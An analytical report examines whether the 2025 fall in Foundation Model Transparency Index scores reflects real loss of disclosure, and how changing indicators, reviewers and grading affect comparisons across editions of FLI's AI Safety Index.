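In July 2026 the index's website still presented the December 2025 edition as the latest. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Wan and colleagues in 2026, so some citations give that year, but the edition and its scores are the same.

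The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 data indicators with the official template for that summary. They expect the requirement to raise scores from 2026 onward. If they keep those indicators unchanged in later editions, all of them would be anchors, and the team could measure such a rise directly. The team is also considering more detailed indicators on copyright policy, which would bring back a topic it removed as a separate item in 2025.

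## How much of the 2025 fall in transparency scores reflects less disclosure?

About 11 of the 17 points that the average FMTI score lost in 2025 came from changes in which companies the team scored. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 57.93, and the 2025 average was 40.69. The other 6 points came from lower scores among the nine companies that appeared in both editions. Some of those companies did disclose less, most clearly Meta, but new indicators, new flagship models and, for two companies, a new reporting method also affected their scores.

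### The company scores

| Company | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jamba-1.6 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | −5 | FMTI team |
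| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | o3 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 32 | – | FMTI team |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | Qwen 3 | – | 26 | – | FMTI team |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | −37 | FMTI team |
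| Midjourney | – | Midjourney V7 | – | 14 | – | FMTI team |
| xAI | – | Grok 3 | – | 14 | – | FMTI team |

The last column follows Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the page that collects the 13 reports. All nine returning companies had a new flagship model, so each company's 2024 and 2025 scores are for different models.

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Meta (31 and 28) and for Anthropic (46 and 43). The higher figures are almost certainly the final ones, because with them the 13 scores average 40.69, as published, rather than 40.23. The lower figures appear in a passage on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and may be left over from a draft. They also give Meta's fall since 2024 as 29 points in one place and 23 in another, but 23 is the fall since 2023.

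### A different set of companies

Five entries left the index after 2024: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and Hugging Face with its partners. They had averaged 62.6, so removing them lowers the 2024 average from 57.9 to 55.3. The average for the nine companies scored in both years then fell from 55.3 to 49.2. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average to 40.7. Of the 17.2-point fall, 2.6 points came from the departures, 6.1 from lower scores among the nine companies, and 8.5 from the newcomers.

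The newcomers' scores are useful evidence of how little some important developers disclose, but they can't show a decline because the team did not score any of the four in 2024. xAI, which did not supply a report when the team asked for one, may have been just as secretive in 2024.

The rule for inclusion changed between the two editions. The 2024 average covered only companies that had agreed to write a report, while the 2025 average also covered six that had not. Under the 2024 rule, the 2025 edition would have covered seven companies and averaged 54.1, a fall of 3.8 points instead of 17.2.

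That smaller figure would not have shown the drop in cooperation. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The two lists of companies differ, but only 7 of the 14 companies that reported in 2024 did so again in 2025. Among the other seven, Microsoft declined, Stability AI did not reply, and Anthropic and Mistral did not write their own reports, so the team wrote them.

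Companies gave Wan and colleagues different reasons for declining to write a report. One said it was not an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency did not suit companies focused on business customers. The results cast doubt on the third reason, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Declining to write a report does not remove any facts from public view, but companies had used their 2024 reports to publish new ones, so fewer reports probably meant fewer new facts.

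The average change depends heavily on which companies the comparison includes:

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| All that wrote their own report that year (14, then 7) | 57.9 | 54.1 | −3.8 |
| Scored in both editions (9) | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Wrote their own report in both editions (7) | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
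| Scored in all three editions (6) | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |

The fourth row holds both the companies and the reporting method fixed, but it leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, and Mistral had the largest fall of any company. Removing Mistral alone from the matched panel would shrink the fall from 6.1 points to 2.3, while removing Anthropic alone would hardly change it.

Mistral's decision not to report was probably related to its willingness to disclose. A company that has become more secretive has less reason to fill in a 100-item questionnaire, so a panel limited to repeat reporters will tend to leave out the companies that changed most. That panel's average of −1.9 therefore probably understates the fall in disclosure. The matched panel includes Mistral and so counts the effect of a different reporting method as a loss of transparency, which makes its average of −6.1 an overstatement. If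 writing its own report would have raised Mistral's score by 20 points, for example, the matched panel's average would have fallen by 3.9 points.

The averages also hide large changes that almost cancel out. IBM and Meta were 4 points apart in 2024, but IBM then gained 31 points and Meta lost 29, leaving them 64 apart in 2025. The average change for the seven repeat reporters is a poor summary of the industry because it depends so heavily on these two companies. Excluding IBM makes it a fall of 7.3 points, while excluding Meta turns it from a fall into a rise of 2.7 points.

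The median change was steadier, at −6 for both the nine companies in the matched panel and the seven repeat reporters. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than before, as did five of the seven repeat reporters.

### What a company's own report was worth

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1 points, and the six whose reports were written by the index team averaged 25.0. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information that was not public or was hard to find, which the companies could supply and the team could not. They add that companies that decline to report may also be more secretive in general.

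The gap between companies with and without their own reports was proportionally widest for upstream indicators. Wan and colleagues write that companies without their own reports scored on 25% of the upstream indicators, 57% of the model indicators and 51% of the downstream ones. But at those rates they would have averaged about 44 points, not 25. The percentages fit the published averages if they are instead shares of what the self-reporting companies scored. On that reading, the self-reporting companies averaged about 14 of the 34 upstream points and the others about 3.5.

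For 59% of the upstream indicators (20 of 34), only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% of model indicators and 22% of downstream ones. IBM wrote its own report and earned all 34 upstream points, so every upstream indicator that all six companies without their own reports missed counts toward the 59%. The figure would be the same whether those six had published the information and searching failed to find it, or had kept it secret.

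To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or terms of use, which the team could have found without a company's help. The self-reporting companies averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others 3.5, so the self-reporters do seem to be more open in general. All 13 companies earned the points for terms of use and a change log, which makes the relative difference look smaller. On the remaining four indicators, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. The second group therefore scored 58% as much as the first, not far above the 46% for the index as a whole. General secrecy could explain more of the gap than the six-point comparison suggests, but four indicators are too few to settle the matter.

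Companies that left the team to write their reports did not always score low. Anthropic did so and scored 46, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta, which all wrote their own. However, Anthropic worked extensively with the team after seeing its draft, and Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company put in more or less effort than in 2024.

Mistral's upstream score, which fell from 15 points to zero, is a clearer sign that the method mattered. Mistral had earned seven of the 15 points by reporting that it used no outside data labor, which the team was unlikely to learn by searching. The missing report could therefore account for nearly half of the fall, even if Mistral's use of labor had not changed.

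The way a company words its answer can also affect its score. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* shows that AI21 Labs earned the point for data processing methods by describing a pipeline of "selection, curation, filtering, augmentation and ingestion". Those terms are hardly more specific than the "cleaning" and "filtering" that earned Anthropic no point, but AI21 presented them as the whole process. A company that reads the scoring notes can phrase its answer to fit them, while the team has to work with documents the company wrote for other readers.

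Missing evidence cannot explain every lost point, because companies also refused outright to disclose some information. Google acknowledged on 30 indicators that it did not publish the information, Amazon did so on 33, and Anthropic stated on 27 that the information was proprietary. Google explained some of its refusals by saying that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt that data, and that figures on computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Such refusals show that a company is withholding information now, but not that it used to share it. In some cases companies had previously left the answer blank, so they may have been withholding the same information before and only acknowledged it in 2025.

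### How large a difference is too small to matter?

In 2024, the two scorers initially agreed on 85.3% of judgments, which left an average of 14.7 disputed indicators per company. In 2025, initial agreement was 89.4%, which left an average of 10.6. Another pair of scorers might have settled some of those disputes differently.

These rates give a rough way to judge whether a small change in score is noise. If every disputed indicator were a coin toss worth one point, a company's score would have a standard deviation (a measure of typical random variation) of 1.9 points in 2024 and 1.6 in 2025. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores would be about 2.5 points. By the usual rule of thumb, a change of less than two standard deviations, or about 5 points, could easily be noise.

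Amazon's loss of 2 points is well inside that range. Anthropic's 5-point loss and Google's 6-point loss are near its edge, and the other six companies' changes are far outside it. For the average of the seven repeat reporters, two standard deviations is 1.9 points, which equals the fall in that average. The matched panel's fall of 6.1 points is too large for random scoring differences to explain.

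The coin-toss assumption probably overstates the noise, because discussion should settle many disputes correctly. But the assumption leaves out any shift in strictness that both scorers shared. Some of the improvement in agreement may also reflect easier cases, since scorers have less to disagree about when a company scores 95 or 14 than when it scores 50.

Talks with the companies probably moved scores more than disagreements between scorers did. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs gained 19 points after responding to its draft, so its earlier score was 47. Its final score was 9 points below its 2024 score, but without those exchanges it would have fallen by 28. Some of the 19 points presumably reflect new disclosures, and others clearer descriptions of old ones. A company's willingness to spend a few weeks answering questions can therefore affect its score by more than the year-on-year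 change.

### Did companies stop disclosing the same facts?

Total scores cannot show how much less the matched panel disclosed, even with the reporting method held fixed, because the indicators also changed. Stricter rules lowered scores, but the new credit for admitting that another party holds the information could have raised them. The net effect is unknown, so the loss of disclosure could be larger or smaller than the panel's 6.1-point fall suggests. High scores were still possible under the new rubric, since IBM scored 95 on it, while the best score on the old one was 85.

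Wan and colleagues therefore also look for companies that disclosed a fact in 2024 but not in 2025. Several of the indicators in their examples had changed, although they present the comparison as holding both companies and indicators fixed. For the changed indicators, it helps to do a small-scale rescoring that checks whether the 2024 answer would have earned the point under the 2025 rules.

| Company and topic | 2024 answer | 2025 answer | Indicator | Would the 2024 answer score in 2025? |
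|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, data size | 1.2 trillion tokens | Size of the model, not of the data | Possibly unchanged | Yes |
| Meta, computing hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 processors | Type of processor and hours of use, but no number | Renamed, possibly otherwise unchanged | Yes |
| OpenAI, compute provider | Microsoft Azure | None | Replaced "hardware owner" | Yes |
| Mistral, open weights | Open (Mistral 7B) | Closed (Medium 3) | Replaced "full external model access" | Yes |
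| Amazon, model versions | Labels each version and gives notice of new ones | No public protocol | Broadened | Unclear |
| Meta, model behavior | Three categories of risky content | None | Probably unchanged | Probably |

At most three of these six examples, those on data size, computing hardware and model behavior, rest on the nine unchanged indicators. The OpenAI example is still good evidence. The 2025 scoring notes list Microsoft Azure as an acceptable kind of answer, so the new wording cannot explain the lost point. OpenAI also wrote its own report, so the team cannot have overlooked the answer.

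AI21 did answer the question on data size, although the entry in Wan and colleagues' table reads "No disclosure." Stanford CRFM records its answer as 398 billion parameters for the larger version of Jamba and 52 billion for the smaller. Parameters are a model's weights, but the question was about its training data. AI21 may have misread the question, although it had a chance to correct the answer when the team sent its draft. Either way, the size of the training data was public for Jurassic-2 and is missing from the report on Jamba.

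Meta lost credit for hardware even though it still disclosed some of the information. It published the type of processor it used for Llama 4 and the total processor time, 7.38 million hours, but not the number of processors. The total is more informative about the amount of computation than the number of processors alone would be, but the 2025 rules give no credit for hardware unless a company discloses the amount as well as the type.

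Mistral lost the point because it was scored on a different model. In 2024 the company chose Mistral 7B as its flagship, and anyone could download that model's weights. In 2025 it did not take part, and the FMTI team apparently picked Medium 3, whose weights are not public. Medium 3 may well have been the better choice for that year, but the lost point does not show that Mistral withdrew anything it had released.

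A company can disclose less detail without losing points. AI21 reported in 2024 that it had trained Jurassic-2 on 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's TPUs, another kind of AI processor. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors in total for Jamba, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. It earned the point in both years.

### The nine unchanged indicators

Wan and colleagues do not publish a score on the nine unchanged indicators, and their paper has too few company-level results to calculate one. The companies' separate reports give a score for every indicator, so anyone who confirms which nine are unchanged could calculate it from those. The published results allow a partial check on the five indicators most likely to be among the nine.

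Two of the five could not have fallen for the matched panel, because all 13 companies published a change log in 2025 and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, no company earned the point for statistics on use by geography in 2024. Writer must have earned the geography point in 2025, since it earned every point for usage data. It may have done so partly by stating what it did not know, so the gain could be smaller than it looks.

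The results for the other three anchors are worse. About half of the companies disclosed the stages of their model's development and the learning objectives at each stage, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decrease from earlier editions. In 2024, learning objectives had been the only upstream indicator among the 20 best-scoring ones. Meta lost the points for development stages and learning objectives, and for the third anchor, permitted and prohibited model behaviors. Its technical report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of content it treated as risky, such as criminal activity and unqualified medical advice, but Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

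Meta provides the best evidence of reduced disclosure by any company in the index. It wrote its own report in both years and lost at least three of the five most likely anchors, and its missing technical report would count as a loss under any rubric. But this does not show that its whole 29-point fall reflects reduced disclosure.

A wider decline is easiest to see in the compute subdomain, because the team kept most of the old questions. The average compute score fell from 51% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Two of the nine indicators in 2025 had no close predecessor (compute used for research and experiments, and how compute is divided among teams), but without them the 2025 average would still have been 27%. IBM and Writer each earned all nine compute points, while the other seven companies in the matched panel earned six points between them. AI21 Labs met at least six of the seven compute indicators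 in 2024 and two of nine in 2025.

The departing companies account for part of this fall too. Hugging Face and its partners had earned every upstream point in 2024, so the matched panel probably started below 51%. Some of the 2025 rules were also more demanding. The rule on development time, for instance, required a company to give both the length of the training run and the hours of hardware use.

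Companies disclosed more in a few areas. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. The 2024 indicators did not cover cost, so a score based on them would not have counted these disclosures. Wan and colleagues also found that 8 of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights against theft. They cite an earlier study in which 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House such protections had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies made new disclosures because of the index.

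### Public claims about the fall

Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that progress in transparency "has deteriorated", citing the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 (the 2025 average is 40.69, given as 41 on the index's website). In their introduction they go further, describing the progress of 2024 as reversed and scores as back at 2023 levels. That is roughly true of the published averages, but those cover different companies in each edition. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025, so they lost about 60% of what they had gained.

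The paper's analysis is more careful than its abstract, and concludes that the situation is more complex than the average suggests. On the index's website, Bommasani and colleagues use the heading "Companies score worse this year", which is easier to defend because it describes scores. Even so, a reader could take it to mean that the same companies scored 17 points lower.

Stanford HAI's article announcing the decline mentions the new criteria but not how much they might matter, and Stanford University repeated its wording. The article also notes that the four new companies all scored in the bottom half, but not that they lowered the average by more than 8 points. It then says Meta and Mistral had become significantly less transparent. The evidence for this is good for Meta but weak for Mistral, because the reporting method, the indicators and the type of model had all changed in Mistral's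 case.

The article cites one piece of evidence that does not depend on the scores. Google was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Such a delay reduces transparency while it lasts, even if the company eventually gets points for the documents.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* mentions neither the new criteria nor the new companies in its sentence on the decline. That sentence also treats 2024 and 2025 as parts of one trend. However, the 2024 rise came mostly from facts that companies supplied for their reports, and six of the companies scored in 2025 wrote no report.

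Most of the companies scored in both years received lower scores under the new criteria, and some of them, especially Meta, stopped disclosing particular facts about how they train their models. IBM and Writer scored higher and published facts that few or no other companies disclosed. It is fair to say that transparency declined at Meta, and that several companies became less transparent about computing power. But the 17-point fall is not enough to show a decline across the whole industry, because 11 of the points came from a change in the companies scored.

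## How have the AI Safety Index's criteria changed, and can its grades be compared?

FLI replaced most of the AI Safety Index's indicators after the first edition and has changed few since, but its grades still can't be compared closely across editions. Reviewers grade whole domains rather than single indicators, so their standards can shift even when the indicators stay the same. DeepSeek had no published safety framework in any of the three editions that covered it, yet its score went from 0.37 to 1.02 to 0.47. Some large changes in score probably reflect changes in conduct, but a small one, like the fall that gave OpenAI a downward arrow in 2026, is not evidence that conduct changed.

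### The four editions side by side

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| – Risk assessment | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| – Current harms | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| – Safety frameworks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| – Existential safety | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| – Governance and accountability | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| – Information sharing | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
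| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Companies that answered | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidence up to | 27 Nov 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 Nov 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Grade scale | A+ (4.3) to F (0) | Same | Same | Same |

The first column follows the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, which called the last domain "Transparency & Communication". FLI's full Summer 2025 report confirms the count of 33 indicators. FLI describes the index as biannual, but in late August 2026 its website still listed the July edition as the latest.

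The rule for choosing companies changed too. FLI picked the first six for their expected ability to build the most powerful models by 2025. It later relied on a public leaderboard of models but made exceptions to keep Meta in Winter 2025 and DeepSeek in Summer 2026, although neither had a frontier model at the time. FLI added Mistral in 2026 because it had decided to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

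### What FLI added, dropped and moved

| Edition | Added | Dropped | Replaced, split or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities in tests; independent review of safety evaluations; internal monitoring and control; system prompts; behavior specifications; G7 reporting; incident reporting; survey engagement; one Stanford safety benchmark | Access for outside researchers after release; risk assessment before development; capability goals; carbon offsets; data crawling; board; leadership; partnerships; internal review; mission; compliance with public commitments; military use; terms of service; testimony to policymakers; FMTI score; transparency of safety evaluations | Four indicators from SaferAI replaced eight on safety frameworks; new robustness tests replaced two jailbreak leaderboards; whistleblowing became three indicators; lobbying moved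 to governance |
| Winter 2025 | Signing the EU code of practice; the 2024 Seoul safety commitments; endorsement of a statement on superintelligence | None | Center for AI Safety benchmarks replaced two robustness tests; lobbying moved to information sharing |
| Summer 2026 | Major safety incidents and response; military use of AI | None | None |

When matched by name and topic, only about 16 of the 42 indicators from 2024 have a clear successor in the Summer 2025 list. Every safety framework indicator changed, because FLI adopted a structure from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

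FLI also stopped using the FMTI score as an indicator. While it was in use, any weakness in the FMTI's evidence carried over to the Index, and xAI and Zhipu AI had no score because the FMTI had not covered them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it kept 32 of 34 indicators for Winter 2025, but comparing the published lists gives 31 of 33, with four new ones. FLI's count of new indicators seems to leave out the Center for AI Safety benchmarks, which it describes as a replacement. FLI also does not mention in its account of the changes that it moved the lobbying indicator to another domain and renamed it "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations". It added three indicators to the information sharing domain, one of which concerns a statement that FLI issued. The domain also has an indicator on answering FLI's survey, so two of its ten indicators depend on a company's response to FLI.

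The 2026 indicator on military use brought back a topic that FLI had covered under governance in 2024 and then dropped for two editions.

### How reviewers arrive at a grade

FLI averages the grades within each domain and then across the six domains, so each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighed the indicators in a domain equally, moving the lobbying indicator from governance, which had five indicators in Summer 2025, to information sharing, which had ten in Winter 2025, would have halved its weight from one thirtieth of the overall score to one sixtieth.

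Reviewers grade only the domains they know best, so the number of graders behind a domain score is uncertain. At least four reviewers graded each domain in 2024, and FLI required at least three in Winter 2025. If three reviewers grade a domain and one changes a grade by a full letter, the domain score moves by 0.33 and the overall score by 0.06.

FLI asks reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards, not against each other, so a weak competitor should not make a company look better. But an absolute standard can still become harder to meet. Safeguards that were adequate for the models of 2024 may be inadequate for a model that can find unknown software flaws by itself, so a reviewer could fairly lower a company's grade even if its safeguards had not changed. The lower grade would reflect a wider gap between capability and safety, which is what FLI wants to measure, but it would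 not mean that the company was making less effort.

The AI Safety Index has no rule for scoring individual indicators, so none of the 35 indicators shared by its last two editions is an anchor in the strict sense. Readers can still directly compare some facts in the grading sheets, such as whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
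|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI until 2025) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The six companies graded in both of the first two editions gained an average of 0.32 points from the first to the second. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported in its newsletter that one reviewer, Stuart Russell, thought the findings indicated some progress. That is hard to confirm from the scores because the list of indicators changed. In risk assessment, one of the more stable domains, four of the six indicators were carried over, and the six companies' average fell from 1.65 to 1.31.

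The Future of Life Institute (FLI) titled its press release for the second edition *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*. Google DeepMind's score had risen by 0.21, but OpenAI's had risen by 0.78. Much of OpenAI's gain came from domains whose criteria had changed. In 2024 the current harms domain included two leaderboards for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Google DeepMind's models did best on these tests, and OpenAI's were particularly vulnerable. FLI then replaced both leaderboards, and OpenAI's score in the domain rose from 1.68 to 3.0 while Google DeepMind's stayed at 2.5. This domain accounts for 0.22 of the 0.57 points by which OpenAI gained on Google DeepMind.

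OpenAI's grade for transparency and communication also rose, from a D- to a B under the domain's new name. This added between 0.34 and 0.38 points to its overall score, nearly half of its total gain. OpenAI had refused to take part in the 2024 survey, which lowered its grade in that domain by one step, but it answered the 2025 survey. A step is presumably a third of a letter, or about 0.06 points in the overall score, so removing the penalty explains little of the gain. New indicators on system prompts, behavior specifications and incident reporting probably mattered more, since OpenAI had published a detailed behavior specification and regular reports on misuse.

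### Large changes with few new indicators

FLI made far fewer changes between Summer and Winter 2025. The table shows how scores in each domain changed for the seven companies graded in both editions.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.68 | −0.37 | +0.50 | +0.22 | −0.88 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
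| OpenAI | +0.80 | −1.23 | +0.55 | +0.33 | +0.84 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Google DeepMind | +0.88 | −0.40 | +0.95 | +0.38 | +0.80 | −0.72 | +0.32 |
| xAI | +1.18 | −0.93 | 0.00 | +0.17 | −0.65 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Meta | +0.18 | −0.32 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.43 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | +1.15 | 0.00 | +0.88 | +0.33 | −0.27 | +0.92 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek | +1.00 | +0.82 | +0.55 | 0.00 | −0.21 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
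| Mean | +0.84 | −0.35 | +0.51 | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.25 | +0.24 |

Current harms was the only domain whose average score fell, and its robustness tests had changed again. FLI dropped two one-off evaluations, by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Cisco, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with benchmarks that the Center for AI Safety ran on the latest models. This was a sensible choice for later comparisons, but it meant the scores could no longer be compared with July's. OpenAI's score in the domain fell from 3.0 to 1.77, almost back to its 2024 level. The companies' conduct also affected the scores. Reviewers criticized OpenAI over cases of psychosis and suicide among users, and Anthropic lost credit because it had started training on users' conversations by default.

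The changes in the governance column probably came from moving the lobbying indicator out of that domain. In July, reviewers had given lobbying significant weight. They praised Anthropic and the chief executive of xAI for supporting AI safety laws, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against such laws. Once lobbying no longer counted towards governance, the grades for Anthropic and xAI in that domain fell, while those for the other three companies rose.

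Other changes may also have contributed to this pattern. OpenAI had completed a restructuring that one reviewer called "far better than expected", and Google DeepMind had described its whistleblowing policy in the survey for the first time. The change in marks was not simply mirrored under information sharing, where OpenAI's score stayed at 3.0, but lobbying was only one of that domain's ten indicators by then.

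The risk assessment domain is the best test of hidden drift, because FLI kept all six of its indicators and only slightly reworded the one on bug bounties. All seven companies' scores rose in this domain, by an average of 0.84 points, the largest rise of any domain. Changes in the flagship model assessed explain only part of this, because FLI assessed Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek on R1 both times, and their scores still rose by 0.88 and 1.00 points.

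Some of the rise reflects new information. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), xAI and Z.ai shared more about how they assess risks, and Google DeepMind answered the survey's questions on external testing. But Anthropic's score rose from 2.5 to 3.18 even though it had arguably gone backward on one indicator. In July, reviewers praised it as the only company to run a human uplift trial, an experiment on whether a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. It ran no such trial for its next flagship model, and FLI listed this as a deterioration. DeepSeek rose from 0 to 1.00, although FLI was still urging it to publish basic model evaluations. Reviewers seem to have graded this domain more generously than they had five months earlier.

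### What is no safety framework worth?

Several companies have never published a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks would make a developer add safeguards or stop. The safety frameworks domain mainly covers these documents, so the scores of companies that have never had one are a useful check on whether the grading has changed between editions.

In December 2024, xAI, Zhipu AI and Meta had no framework and each received 0.35. In July 2025, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had no framework and each received 0. In December 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received 0.55, and Z.ai received 0.88, partly for investing in a safety team. In 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, which means at least 0.7, while DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The Future of Life Institute attributes the credit to safety teams and to commitments the companies had signed. Reviewers can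 reasonably reward those things, but in July 2025 they gave no credit to Zhipu AI, which had already signed the Seoul commitments.

These differences shift the overall score by up to 0.15 points. That is small compared with the changes in the table of scores, but larger than the 2026 changes for four of the eight returning companies.

One likely cause is the context FLI gave reviewers. In July 2025 it acknowledged that its method was Western-centric and might lower the scores of Chinese companies, which operate under binding rules and publish fewer voluntary policies. It added an explanation of Chinese regulation to the grading sheets for the next edition. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek then gained 0.50 and 0.65 points, while the five Western companies gained 0.11 on average. Reviewers commended practices that Chinese law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

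The new context may have made the grades fairer. But China's main rules on generative AI had applied since 2023, so any credit for complying with them reflected a change in the evidence rather than in conduct. In the same edition, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined the review panel, and nobody left. Because FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, outsiders can't separate the effect of the new context from that of the new reviewers.

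FLI kept the explanation of Chinese regulation in 2026, but DeepSeek lost 0.55 of the 0.65 points it had gained, and Z.ai lost about half of its gain. Reviewers had also become more critical of companies that relied on the law. They called deferring to government guidance "complete passivity" when it was a company's whole strategy for existential safety. FLI wrote that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership.

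### Drift from outside sources

The four safety framework indicators have had nearly identical names since Summer 2025, but SaferAI's part in the grading has changed. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) imported SaferAI's assessment of each framework and let the reviewers decide how to weigh its parts. FLI said this weighting was why its scores differed from SaferAI's. From Winter 2025 it used SaferAI's set of indicators but left all the scoring to its own reviewers. In 2026 it also drew on evidence SaferAI had collected.

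The average score in this domain rose by 0.51 points when the reviewers took over the scoring. Google DeepMind had added misalignment and harmful manipulation to its framework by then, so its 0.95-point rise has some basis in what the company did. For the other companies, a reader can't tell whether scores changed because the frameworks improved or because different people scored them.

The existential safety domain depends on an outside source in another way. One of its four indicators covers published research on AI safety. In 2024 FLI took the evidence from a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In 2025 it switched to the list on AI Lab Watch. That site's updates stopped in September 2025, so FLI had to find the next eight months of research itself for the 2026 edition. It had also been adding companies that the site did not cover. Whoever compiles such a list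 decides what counts as safety research, which can make a company's record look longer or shorter.

Benchmarks can change in the same way, and FLI describes the Center for AI Safety's tests as ongoing. Even if the tests stay the same, a newer model's score may mean less, because developers can train their models to do well on them. One reviewer warned in Winter 2025 that companies sometimes game such benchmarks.

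### How the 2026 "grade trend" works

FLI added a row called "Grade Trend" to the Summer 2026 scorecard. It shows each company's Winter 2025 letter grade, with an arrow if the grade has changed. The arrows point down for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, and up for Meta.

The numerical scores show a different pattern. FLI published only letter grades for the 2026 domains, so the last two columns of the table below give ranges. These ranges are correct if FLI rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter grade, as it did for every overall score in all four editions. A C in current harms, for example, would mean a score from 2.00 to 2.29.

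| Company | Change in overall score | Arrow | Change in current harms | Average change in the other five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | None | +0.27 to +0.56 | −0.13 to −0.07 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | Down | +0.23 to +0.52 | −0.14 to −0.08 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | None | −0.10 to +0.19 | −0.12 to −0.06 |
| Meta | +0.22 | Up | −0.63 to −0.34 | +0.33 to +0.39 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | Down | +0.70 to +0.99 | −0.48 to −0.43 |
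| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | None | +0.27 to +0.56 | −0.24 to −0.18 |
| xAI | −0.52 | Down | −0.57 to +0.12 | −0.65 to −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | Down | −0.97 to −0.68 | −0.52 to −0.46 |

OpenAI got its arrow because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far and Alibaba Cloud's almost four times as far, but neither company got an arrow because neither crossed a grade boundary. If three reviewers had graded each domain, two of the 18 grades dropping by one step, such as from a B to a B-, would explain OpenAI's fall.

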